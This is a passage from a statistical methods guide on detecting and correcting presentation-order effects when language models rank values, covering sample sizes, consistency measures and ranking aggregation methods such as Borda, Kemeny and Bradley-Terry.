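Xu and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 or 1 barely changed the position bias in any of their six models. At temperature 0, using ten balanced orders improved the models' agreement with human ratings, while repeating one fixed order ten times achieved only 8% of that improvement. Three balanced orders achieved 70% of it, and five achieved 87%.

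A model can choose almost the same answers when prompts are repeated, even if order affects its choices. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies, repeated 493 identical pairwise requests and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In other cases, nearly all of the disagreement between orders could be noise. When Ok and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Terra the same multiple-choice questions twice, its answers differed in 6.2% of cases when the order stayed the same and 6.7% when it changed. A few repeats in a fixed order provide a useful baseline, but most calls should use new orders.

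### How many orders to run

The simplest way to set the number of orders is to decide how precisely the study has to measure a pair's win rate. Suppose honesty ranks above kindness in a share *p* of *R* random orders, with one answer per order. The standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *R*), which is never more than 0.5 / √*R*. To place a win rate two standard errors away from an even split, the researcher needs about

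*R* = 1 / *d*²,

where *d* is the distance between the win rate and 0.5.

| True win rate | Orders needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 70% | 25 |
| 60% | 100 |
| 55% | 400 |

These are minimums. The observed win rate will fall short of the true one about half the time, so a researcher who wants roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about twice as many orders. A study of 20 values that aims to detect win rates of 70% could run 40 or 60 orders, which is two or three complete Williams squares, and would have to treat pairs with win rates closer to 50% as unresolved. The formula slightly overestimates the number needed when the orders are balanced, because balancing removes the uncertainty about which item came first more often.

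For a fixed number of calls, sampling more orders usually gives a more precise estimate than repeating a few. Suppose honesty ranks above kindness 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, and nothing else about the order matters. The variance of a single answer is 0.24, of which 0.09 comes from the order and 0.15 from randomness in the model's answers. With 100 random orders and one answer each, the standard error is √(0.24 / 100), or about 0.05. With five random orders and 20 answers each, it is √(0.09 / 5 + 0.15 / 100), or about 0.14. If honesty comes first in exactly half of 100 orders, with one answer each, the standard error falls to √(0.15 / 100), or about 0.04.

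For a pair of values, the researcher splits the calls equally between the two orders and repeats them if more precision is needed. When the model ranks a full list of four values, running all 24 orders takes so few calls that there is little reason to choose among them. If the model always gives the same answer to an identical prompt, the resulting win rates have no sampling error for that prompt wording. When using several Williams squares, the researcher should randomly reassign the values to the letters for each square. Orders within a square depend on one another, so a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, has to resample whole squares. Li and Ding point out that this works only when there are many squares.

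The 70% that Xu and colleagues reached with three orders is average agreement with human scores, which can stay steady while individual results change. Switching from one fixed order to ten balanced ones changed which of four responses scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. Three to five orders can be enough for an average over hundreds of questions, but not for determining whether a model ranks honesty above kindness.

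### When the list is too long to balance

A Williams square needs only as many orders as the list has items (twice as many for an odd number), so it can be practical even when there are too many possible orders to run them all. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used one for ten frameworks of psychotherapy and repeated each order three times, for 30 runs per case. All 16 models received the same orders, so differences between them can't come from some models getting more favorable orders. The study also fixed the random seed for the order plan so that other researchers can reproduce it.

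For 140 statements, a full square takes 140 long prompts. If that is too many, a researcher can draw random orders and run each one together with its reverse. With ten random orders and their reversals, each item in any pair comes first in exactly ten of the 20 prompts, and drawing new orders keeps the same items from always being at the ends. A researcher can also divide the statements randomly into ten blocks of 14, arrange the blocks by a ten-item Williams square, and shuffle the statements inside each block every time. After ten orders, every statement has appeared once in each tenth of the list. Statements in the same block stay close together throughout, so a second round should use new blocks.

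A study with many separate questions can also spread the orders across them. *CCD-Bench* balances the positions of its ten answers across 2,182 dilemmas, using a separate Latin square for each of seven domains, such as family and work. A Latin square is any set of orders that puts every item in each position once, including simple rotation. This design balances the totals without extra model calls, which is enough to support a claim about how often a model favours one culture's answers overall. But each dilemma appears in only one order, so the results can't show whether the model would choose the same answer to a particular dilemma in a different order.

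## Testing the collected rankings for order effects

Suppose a model has ranked honesty, kindness, fairness and freedom five times in each of the four orders of a Williams square, and some of the 20 rankings differ. The first step is to separate order effects from randomness in the model's answers, because randomness inflates most of the other measures.

### Repeats in one order against different orders

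Twenty rankings form 190 pairs. In 40 pairs, both rankings came from the same presentation order, and in the other 150 they came from different ones. The researcher averages Kendall's tau over each group. If order has no effect, the two averages should be about equal, however random the model is.

The size of the gap has a simple meaning. Let honesty rank above kindness with probability *p*₁ in one order and *p*₂ in another. Two runs in the same order agree about the pair with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and two runs in different orders agree with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). The average agreement within the two orders, minus the agreement between them, is

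(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Suppose a model ranks one value above another with probability 0.8 in one list order and 0.4 in the other. Two runs then agree on that pair 60% of the time on average if they use the same order, and 44% of the time if they use different orders. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the 0.4 shift in probability. Tau is twice the share of agreeing pairs minus 1, so the gap in tau is twice the average squared shift over all pairs of values. In the ten-film experiment by Bito and colleagues, tau was 0.90 for identical prompts and 0.63 for reversed lists. Assuming both orders were equally noisy, this gap of 0.27 is as large as if reversal had always flipped 13.5% of the pairs and left the rest unchanged.

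A shuffling test shows whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of the code they write, uses one to check whether the ranking depends on the programming language. It shuffles the language labels among the measurements for each problem, recalculates the average tau 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled average is as low as the real one. To test for order effects, the researcher shuffles the presentation-order labels among the 20 rankings. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

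Repeats are necessary even at temperature 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates among the reasons identical prompts can still get different answers. It also warns about caching, which makes the model look more repeatable than it is when the provider returns a stored answer.

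In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave models that read text and images the same question in six orders, and counted the question as flipped if any of the six answers differed. For two Gemini models at temperature 0, they also ran one order six times.

| Material and model | Flipped in six repeats of one order | Flipped across six orders |
|---|---|---|
| Medical images, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% |
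| Medical images, Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% |
| Medical text passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% |
| Medical text passages, Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% |

Randomness alone would have produced between 30% and about 70% of the flips in the last column. Paruchuri and colleagues use the difference between the columns to estimate how much instability order adds, and they found that this estimate is no longer informative at temperatures of 0.7 and above.

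The reason is that with six answers, even moderate randomness produces at least one disagreement on nearly every question. For the earlier pair, with probabilities of 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other, three runs in each order produce a disagreement 97% of the time. Six runs in the 0.4 order do so 95% of the time, and six in the 0.8 order 74%. The apparent effect of order is therefore 2 or 23 percentage points, depending on which order the researcher repeated. Average agreement doesn't saturate like this, but the repeats should still cover more than one order.

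Some studies reshuffle the options on every run, which is good for averages but makes it impossible to separate order effects from sampling randomness afterwards. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models each of its questions about nuclear policy five times, at a temperature of 1. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts about escalation. Each run had a new random option order, so the 43% reflects order effects as well as randomness, although the paper describes it as agreement across identical runs. Repeating a few hundred of the prompts in a fixed order would have been enough to separate the two.

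### How often each position reaches the top

A position-exposure curve shows how often the item at each position in the prompt ends up in the top *k* of the model's ranking. If position has no effect, the curve for a list of *K* items is flat at *k*/*K*. With four values and *k* = 1, that is 25% at every position. If the model copies the order of the list, the curve is at 100% for the first position and 0% for the others.

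The choice of orders determines how much the curve varies by chance. If each item appears equally often in each position, as in a Williams square, any unevenness in the curve comes from rankings that changed between orders. With 20 random orders, each point on the curve has a standard error of about 10 percentage points when the expected value is 25%, so a dip to 15% is weak evidence of an order effect.

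Grouping neighbouring positions helps with long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) divides lists of 160 candidates into five bins from front to back. Although the correct answers were spread evenly, most models' choices were concentrated near the front, and this concentration increased as the lists grew. A control with the index numbers reversed suggested that the order of the candidates mattered more than their numbering.

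A chi-square test can check whether the counts differ from an even split, but it assumes that the answers are independent, and several answers to the same question are not independent. Jensen and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparisons between models by treating each scenario, rather than each answer, as the unit of analysis. A lean can also be statistically significant but small, as were many of those that Chetvergov and colleagues measured.

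A flat curve doesn't show that the rankings are stable. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) points out that a model can favour no position overall and still be sensitive to reordering, although a model that is insensitive to reordering can't favour a position. In *Bits or permutations?*, for example, Khan, L and Misri (2026) gave 1,200 four-option questions to Qwen3 1.7B in eight orders. Moving 7% of its answers would have split them evenly over A to D, but 55% of the questions got a different answer in at least one order. The model's lean towards A on some questions had largely cancelled its lean towards other letters on the rest.

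### How often a pair reverses

The next check is to count how often the winner of each pair of values changes when the values are presented in a different order. For full rankings, Frohmann and colleagues present the items in ten random orders, calculate the share of item pairs that swap places between every two of the resulting rankings, and average those shares. Their index is 0 if the model ignores order and 0.5 if its rankings are unrelated to each other.

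Reversal rates depend on how reversals are counted. For the smaller Qwen3 0.6B, Khan and colleagues found that two orders produced different answers on 42% of questions on average, while the answers to 77% of questions changed at least once across the eight orders. The "at least once" rate can only grow as more orders are added, so the rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of orders. The rate expected by chance also depends on the number of options, since two random guesses disagree 50% of the time with two options and 75% of the time with four.

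It helps to list the reversals by how close each pair was. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of a model's two leading options in the original order. In a typical case, a question that flipped had a smaller gap than one that didn't about 85% of the time. A reversal between values that are usually far apart suggests a strong position effect, or an item whose wording the model interprets differently depending on the other items listed with it.

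For a study with many pairs and several prompt versions, a single mixed-effects model can estimate how much of the variation in win rates comes from each source. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses one to separate differences between prompts from sampling noise, and typically attributes 1% to 20% of the variance to the prompt. Such a model could also include presentation order as a source of variation.

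### Whether one ranking fits all the pairs

Even if no pair reverses, the winners may form cycles instead of a ranking. A cycle of three items is called a circular triad. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recommends a coefficient of consistency that a researcher can calculate from comparisons already collected, without knowing a true ranking. If *d* is the number of circular triads, the coefficient is

ζ = 1 − *d* / *d*max,

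where *d*max, the largest possible number, is (*n*³ − 4*n*) / 24 for an even number of items and (*n*³ − *n*) / 24 for an odd number. A value of 1 means that the picks contain no cycles.

The chance level of ζ is above zero and depends on the number of values. If every pick is a coin toss, a quarter of all triples are circular on average. With four values, that is one circular triple out of a possible two, so ζ is 0.5. With 20 values, it is 285 out of a possible 330, so ζ is 0.14. A ζ of 0.5 is therefore unremarkable for four values but strong evidence of some structure for 20.

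This check also has to come after the others, because a model that always picks the first option can score a perfect 1 when the researcher asks about each pair in only one order.

### Flat exposure and unstable rankings

*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* applies versions of these checks together. Its most useful result is that a correction method can even out the effect of position and find more relevant items, yet produce the rankings that agree least with one another.

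The study tested Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on MovieLens and Amazon Books. A conventional recommender picked the candidates, and the models ranked each list once for each of 20 random input orders. For items *i* and *j*, let *q* be the share of the 20 rankings that place *i* above *j*. The study derived three measures from these rankings.

Pairwise instability asks whether *q* depends on where the two items stood. The researchers divide the list into regions, such as head, middle and tail, and calculate *q* separately for every combination, for example with *i* in the head and *j* in the tail. The instability of the pair is

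highest *q* in any combination − lowest *q* in any combination,

and the score for the list is the average over all pairs. A list of 25 items has 300.

Global inconsistency measures how poorly a single ranking fits the 20 observed rankings. A search looks for the ranking they contradict least, and the score is the share of observed rankings that contradict it on a pair, averaged over all pairs. If 18 of the 20 rankings put honesty above kindness and the fitted ranking does too, that pair contributes 0.10 to the average.

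Output consistency is the average tau between the 20 rankings.

The study compared a plain listwise prompt with three methods meant to reduce position bias. Bootstrapping combines three shuffled runs by Borda count, which adds up each item's places across the runs. SGS picks one item at a time and reshuffles the rest. STELLA measures a model's position errors on calibration lists, then corrects for them. The table gives results for 25 items, with MovieLens before the slash and Amazon Books after it. The hit rate is conventionally the share of lists with at least one relevant item in the top five.

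| Model and method | Hit rate | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | 0.556 / 0.215 | 0.48 / 0.39 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| Llama, bootstrapping | 0.548 / 0.230 | 0.30 / 0.24 | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.80 |
| Llama, STELLA | 0.592 / 0.235 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| Llama, SGS | 0.563 / 0.212 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
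| Mistral, plain | 0.479 / 0.233 | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Mistral, bootstrapping | 0.479 / 0.232 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Mistral, STELLA | 0.549 / 0.244 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.11 |
| Mistral, SGS | 0.484 / 0.234 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Qwen, plain | 0.534 / 0.253 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Qwen, bootstrapping | 0.545 / 0.254 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
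| Qwen, STELLA | 0.553 / 0.259 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| Qwen, SGS | 0.537 / 0.246 | 0.27 / 0.22 | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.80 |

STELLA had the highest hit rate in all six combinations of model and dataset, and a higher nDCG for the top five places than the plain prompt in five of the six. It also had by far the lowest agreement between orders. In the study's exposure curves for Llama on MovieLens, the plain prompt favoured late positions, bootstrapping reduced the slope, and STELLA and SGS both had flatter curves. The two look about equally good on those curves alone, but tau between orders was 0.12 for STELLA and 0.83 for SGS.

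A program that ranked items at random would also have a flat curve, with an average tau of 0. STELLA isn't random, but its updates use only the position of the model's top-ranked item, which probably leaves the order of the lower items poorly determined. It also shuffles the list internally, as do bootstrapping and SGS, so it might return different rankings for the same input. Repeated runs with the same input order would show how much of the disagreement comes from those shuffles, but the study includes none.

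The evidence on relevance is weaker than the evidence on agreement. The hit rates on Amazon Books are only 0.21 to 0.26. If a list of 25 contains one relevant book, a random top five includes it 20% of the time, and the chance of a hit is higher if the list contains several. A score for random rankings would help here too, particularly because the method whose rankings were nearly unrelated had the highest hit rate.

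The four methods come out in the same order on all three consistency measures, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be. If *i* beats *j* in *w* of the 20 orders, then *i* and *j* switch places in *w*(20 − *w*) of the 190 comparisons between rankings. The values of *q* therefore determine the average tau, and global inconsistency is calculated from the same values. The researchers acknowledge that the measures are not meant to be statistically independent.

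Global inconsistency also combines the effects of weak majorities and cycles. Suppose every pair among three values splits 60% to 40%. If the majorities form a ranking, the score is 0.40. If they form a cycle, even the best ranking goes against one majority, and the score is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.60) / 3, or 0.47. To isolate the effect of cycles, a researcher can subtract the average minority share, which is 0.40 in both cases.

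### Why the instability score runs high

Pairwise instability has a more serious problem, because it is calculated from the highest and lowest of several averages that each rest on very few observations. With three regions there are nine combinations, so 20 orders provide about two observations for each. Suppose that *i* beats *j* in 19 of the 20 orders and that the one loss could have fallen in any of them. The combination with the loss has a *q* of 0 if it holds one observation, 0.5 if it holds two and 0.67 if it holds three, while the other combinations have a *q* of 1. The instability averages 0.41 over the possible arrangements, or 0.55 if there are two losses.

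If every pair on a list had one such loss, the list would therefore score 0.41, about the same as the plain prompts in the table, even though its rankings would agree with a tau of 0.80. The high score comes from the small cells, not from any effect of the regions.

How to interpret this inflation depends on where the variation comes from. The study's plain prompts involved no randomness, so a model that ignored order would have scored exactly 0, and any positive score on those prompts is evidence of an order effect. But the effect may come from the positions of the other 23 items, or from which items were neighbours, and it would still appear in the score as a difference between regions. The problem is worse in a study that samples its answers, because a model that ignores order completely but prefers honesty to kindness 90% of the time would score about 0.5 on that pair.

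The same bias affects other statistics that can't be negative. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) describes it in a measure of distance between two distributions, where sampling error makes identical groups look different. Its remedy is to shuffle the group labels many times and compare the observed distance with the shuffled results. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) does something similar with question order, comparing its estimated position effects with those from 200 random reorderings of the survey.

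For pairwise instability, the researcher randomly re-matches the 20 rankings with the 20 presentation orders and recalculates the score, repeating this 1,000 times. Moving whole rankings, instead of shuffling each pair separately, preserves the connections between pairs. The average of the 1,000 scores is the score to expect if position had no effect on the rankings. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds this average is evidence that the regions matter.

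The baseline also shows when the measure is uninformative. The next table compares two pairs, each with ten wins for honesty and ten for kindness. The earlier value always wins in one pair, while the winner is unrelated to position in the other. The first two columns of scores use the nine combinations of regions. The last two compare honesty's win rate in the ten orders where it comes first with its win rate in the ten where it comes second.

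| Pair | Nine combinations | Shuffled baseline | First or second | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier value always wins | 1.00 | over 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Winner unrelated to position | over 0.9 | over 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With nine combinations, the two pairs look almost the same, and subtracting the baseline leaves less than 0.1 for a pair that position decides entirely. With two groups of ten, subtracting it leaves 0.83. A study with only 20 orders should therefore use the coarser comparison. Finer regions become useful when each combination holds dozens of observations. Ok and colleagues also subtract the lowest value from the highest, to measure how much accuracy varies as the correct answer moves between letters. Sampling error matters much less in their case because each average covers all the questions in a benchmark.

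Small samples, by contrast, lower global inconsistency, because the fitted ranking adapts to majorities that arise by chance. Among 20 unrelated rankings, the less common order of a pair has an average share of 0.41, not 0.50. STELLA's scores of 0.33 to 0.39 are therefore closer to chance than a comparison with 0.50 suggests.

None of this overturns the study's main finding. Small cells do not inflate average tau, and STELLA's average tau differs from the other methods' by at least 0.46 in every combination of model and dataset.

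### Easy comparisons hide the effect

A test can also fail to find a position effect because the questions are too easy. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, ran every possible answer order for questions from five subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The experiment took 24,000 calls at temperature 0 to four models: GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Tamba committed to predictions by publishing a digital fingerprint of them before seeing half the data.

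Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model answered roughly 60% to 95% of the questions correctly. In some of those cases, mostly with weaker models, the bias fell steadily from option A to option D, while in others only D was at a disadvantage. The leading models score above this range on the standard MMLU, and Tamba argues that the lack of a signal there means the bias can't be measured, not that the models are unbiased.

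Accuracy limits how much position bias can appear in the results. If the correct answer appears equally often in each of four positions, a model that is right 98% of the time can misplace only 2% of its answers. No position's share can then differ from 25% by more than 2 percentage points, however strongly the model favours A when in doubt. Ok and colleagues show that a model must answer a question wrongly in at least one of four rotations for its answer to change, so at 98% accuracy at most 4 × 2% = 8% of questions can change.

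The lower limit is less general. Tamba attributes it to a broad effect of processing load that hides differences between subjects, so the bias itself may still be present. When Khan and colleagues compressed Qwen3 0.6B until its accuracy fell to 25%, the level of guessing, its preference for particular letters was at its strongest. The model would have had to change 62% of its answers to choose each letter equally often.

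If a model strongly prefers one option, such as honesty over cruelty, it will probably choose that option in both orders. Such a pair provides almost no information about the model's position effect. If half the pairs on a list are this lopsided, they can halve the overall reversal rate even though the model is no more stable on the other half. Two models' reversal rates are therefore comparable only on pairs that are about as close for one model as for the other.

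A researcher can test for a position effect by measuring the reversal rate among close pairs, such as the 19 pairs of neighbours in a ranking of 20 values. Adding a few near-synonyms to the list, such as honesty and truthfulness, ensures that some pairs are close. If the same value wins in both orders even in these pairs, the position effect is probably small for this prompt. If the list contains no close pairs, a reversal rate of zero only puts an upper limit on the position effect, and that limit may be high.

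## Combining rankings from several orders into one

Presenting a list to a model in several orders produces several rankings, and most studies need to report one. The common ways of combining them count different things, so they can put different values first even with the same answers.

### Five methods and thirty rankings

Suppose a model ranks honesty, kindness and fairness five times in each of the six possible presentation orders and returns these 30 rankings.

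| Ranking | Times returned |
|---|---|
| honesty, kindness, fairness | 16 |
| kindness, fairness, honesty | 10 |
| honesty, fairness, kindness | 2 |
| fairness, kindness, honesty | 2 |

Honesty ranks above kindness in 18 of the 30, honesty above fairness in 18, and kindness above fairness in 26.

The Borda count gives an item one point for every item below it, so the item in place *r* of a ranking of *n* items gets *n* − *r* points. Sorting by total points gives the same order as sorting by average rank. Honesty gets 18 + 18 = 36 points, kindness 12 + 26 = 38 and fairness 12 + 4 = 16, so kindness comes first.

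The Kemeny ranking is the one that disagrees with the collected rankings on the fewest pairs. It is the ranking *R* that minimises

*D*(*R*, *R*₁) + *D*(*R*, *R*₂) + … + *D*(*R*, *R*ₘ),

where *R*₁ to *R*ₘ are the collected rankings and *D* counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, as in Kendall's tau. The ranking honesty, kindness, fairness has 12 + 12 + 4 = 28 disagreements. Moving kindness above honesty raises the total to 34, and the other four possible rankings have at least 40. Honesty therefore comes first.

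Checking every possible ranking is easy for three values, but twenty values have more than two billion billion possible rankings. Exact solvers can find the best ranking without checking most of them, and good approximations also exist. For example, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* starts from the Borda order and swaps items as long as a swap reduces the disagreements.

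The other three methods are choice models. Each gives every item a score, has a formula that turns scores into probabilities, and looks for the scores that make the observed answers most probable. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that item *i* ranks above item *j* is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

so the difference between two scores θ is the log-odds of one item beating the other. The Thurstone model assumes that an item's appeal varies randomly around an average μ each time, following a bell curve. The item with the higher appeal at that moment wins, which happens with probability Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the unit is the standard deviation of the difference in appeal. *Utility Engineering* fitted a model of this kind to its pairs of outcomes.

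The Plackett-Luce model applies to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices from the top, in which each remaining item has a chance proportional to its weight *w*. The probability of the ranking honesty, kindness, fairness is

*w*(honesty) / [*w*(honesty) + *w*(kindness) + *w*(fairness)] × *w*(kindness) / [*w*(kindness) + *w*(fairness)].

The table gives the results of all five methods for the 30 rankings.

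| Method | Honesty | Kindness | Fairness | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (points) | 36 | 38 | 16 | kindness |
| Kemeny (place) | 1 | 2 | 3 | honesty |
| Bradley-Terry (log-odds against fairness) | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0 | kindness |
| Thurstone (standard deviations above fairness) | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0 | kindness |
| Plackett-Luce (weight) | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.18 | kindness |

### Why honesty wins by one count and loses by the others

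Honesty ranks above each of the other values in 60% of the rankings, so the Kemeny method puts it first. But honesty comes last 12 times and kindness only twice, which gives kindness the better average rank. The Borda method orders values by average rank, so it places kindness above honesty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda favours broad acceptability over winning pairwise comparisons.

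The Bradley-Terry model gives the same order as Borda here because every pair has been compared equally often. In that case, the best-fitting scores predict exactly as many wins for each item as it actually had. For kindness, the model predicts a 52% chance of beating honesty and a 74% chance of beating fairness. That makes 1.27 wins per ranking, or 38 in 30 rankings, which matches its actual total. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the item with more actual wins must have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues give the full proof.

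Raw win counts and Bradley-Terry can produce different rankings when a study compares only a sample of the possible pairs. A value that mostly faced strong rivals will have few wins for that reason alone, and of the two methods only Bradley-Terry adjusts for the strength of the rivals.

Preparing the data slightly differently can also reverse the result. Some studies record only the majority winner of each pair before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland ranking, which sorts items by the number of pairs they win. Honesty wins two pairs, kindness one and fairness none, so honesty moves to the top. Because honesty now never loses, its score has no finite best value, and fitting the model requires a penalty or a prior to keep the score finite.

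The choice of items also affects the combined ranking. Suppose the list also contains truthfulness, and the model treats it exactly like honesty and picks each equally often when comparing the two. Honesty then has 18 + 18 + 15 = 51 points, while kindness has 12 + 12 + 26 = 50. Adding the synonym puts honesty above kindness, although the model's opinion of the two hasn't changed. The same reversal happens with Bradley-Terry scores. Near-synonyms are useful for testing a prompt for position effects, but researchers who add them for that purpose should leave them out when calculating the final ranking.

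Plackett-Luce usually agrees with Bradley-Terry on clear data, but it penalises last places more heavily, because an item ranked last has lost every choice in the series while an item ranked second has lost only one. Suppose a model returns the order honesty, kindness, fairness 41 times and the order kindness, fairness, honesty 19 times. Honesty wins by Borda, with 82 points to kindness's 79, and therefore also by Bradley-Terry, but Plackett-Luce puts kindness first, with a weight of 0.45 to honesty's 0.43.

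It is best to choose the method in advance, because a researcher could otherwise try several and report the one with the most appealing result. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the data to choose it. The procedure splits the rankings randomly into two halves, applies every candidate method to both, and picks the method whose two results agree best on average over many splits. The candidates must treat all items alike, since a method that always ranked items alphabetically would give identical results for both halves. The procedure cannot detect a position bias that favours the same items in every run, because the bias affects both halves in the same way.

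For most value studies, a good default is to report average ranks together with a table of pairwise win rates. Readers can then see when the two disagree, for example when kindness has the best average rank but honesty wins head to head. In that case, the top place is too uncertain to report as a main finding.

### What the scores say about strength

A Kemeny ranking does not show how strongly one item is preferred to another. Honesty would rank above kindness whether it won 16 of their 30 comparisons or all 30, provided the rest of the order stayed the same. Borda points give some information about strength, but they combine an item's results against all the others, so the two-point gap between kindness and honesty does not show that honesty won their direct comparison by 18 to 12.

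Choice models convert strength into probabilities, which makes them easy to overinterpret. The Bradley-Terry scores imply that honesty beats kindness 48% of the time and fairness 72% of the time. The observed rates are 60% for both. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when such a model can represent a set of choices at all. For three items, the condition is that log-odds add up:

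log-odds(honesty over fairness) = log-odds(honesty over kindness) + log-odds(kindness over fairness).

The right side is 0.41 + 1.87 = 2.28, which corresponds to a 91% win rate for honesty over fairness, far from the observed 60%. Researchers should compare predicted and observed win rates in this way before publishing any scores.

Pooling different presentation orders also makes preferences look weaker. Suppose a language model prefers honesty to kindness by 1 in log-odds, and listing an item first adds 3 to its log-odds of winning. Honesty then wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers estimates the preference at 0.2 instead of 1. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit implicitly averages over the influences it leaves out by Borda count. Presentation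 order is one such influence unless the fit includes a term for position.

If two models prefer honesty equally strongly but one is more sensitive to position, that model's pooled scores for honesty and the other values will be closer together, so its preference for honesty will look weaker.

### Shuffle, rank and take the Kemeny ranking

*Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this approach for language models, permutation self-consistency. The name comes from self-consistency, an earlier technique that samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. A majority vote doesn't work well for long rankings, because two runs rarely return the same ranking. Tang and colleagues therefore shuffled the list, had the model rank it, repeated this 20 times, and took the Kemeny ranking of the results.

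Tests of the method used three sorting tasks with 100 lists each. The models had to sort ten arithmetic expressions by value, put ten words in alphabetical order, or unscramble the sentences of a maths problem. The table shows tau with the correct order, multiplied by 100, for a typical single run and for the combined ranking.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
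| Arithmetic | 34.7 → 52.9 | 27.9 → 31.3 | 64.0 → 75.2 | 83.5 → 89.6 |
| Words | 55.3 → 74.2 | 74.6 → 81.0 | 85.9 → 88.1 | 89.9 → 92.0 |
| Sentences | 46.7 → 65.3 | 61.1 → 71.2 | 82.1 → 88.4 | 88.4 → 90.5 |

On arithmetic, GPT-4's misplaced pairs fell from about 3.7 to 2.3 out of 45. On average, five orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that 20 did, and adding more helped much less after five to ten. These models are now old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how much current ones would improve.

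Running additional shuffled orders seems to help far more than choosing the Kemeny method over Borda count, although Tang and colleagues conclude that the choice of aggregation method matters. On arithmetic, GPT-4 scored 83.5 with a single run, 89.2 with Borda count on the same kind of data, and 89.6 with Kemeny. Across all the tasks, Kemeny scored about 0.4 points higher than Borda count on average. In the 2026 recommendation tests, averaging just three orders with Borda count also made rankings noticeably more consistent.

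In search, the benefit depended on whether the model had a position effect to remove. When Tang and colleagues reranked 20 passages from a strong retriever for two sets of queries, GPT-4's nDCG@10 rose from 73.2 to 76.9 on one set and from 72.0 to 78.5 on the other. RankVicuna, a reranker trained on shuffled lists, gained 1.9 and 0.2 points with passages from BM25 but lost 0.5 and 0.7 with passages from the stronger retriever. These were the only losses among the 16 combinations of system and query set. Tang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to RankVicuna's training, which had already made it less sensitive to order.

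To see how the errors depended on position, they also counted how often the model reversed the passages at each pair of places in a list of 20. Because the lists were in random order, a model with no position effect would reverse every pair of places about equally often. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs in the middle of the list more often than pairs near the ends, and GPT-4 reversed pairs near the end more often than pairs near the start. Measuring only how often the first item wins would miss this pattern. The pattern could have a simple cause. A fixed bonus for each place, as in the simplified score *s* = *u* + *b*, also affects some pairs of places more than others, because the difference between the two bonuses varies from pair to pair.

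### What the proof assumes

Tang and colleagues also prove that their method finds the true ranking if it combines enough runs. The proof assumes that a true ranking exists and that every run gets the relative order of some randomly chosen items right, while placing the rest at random. (At least two items have to be right, since one item alone has no relative order.)

Under these assumptions, every pair is more likely to come out right than wrong. A pair may belong to the correctly ordered items, and if it doesn't, its order is a coin toss. Let the chance of an error for any pair be at most 1/2 − δ. A standard inequality then limits the chance that most of *m* runs get a particular pair wrong to e^(−2*m*δ²). With *n* items, the chance that this happens to any pair is at most

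[*n*(*n* − 1) / 2] × e^(−2*m*δ²),

which approaches zero as *m* grows. Once the majority is right about every pair, the Kemeny ranking is the true ranking.

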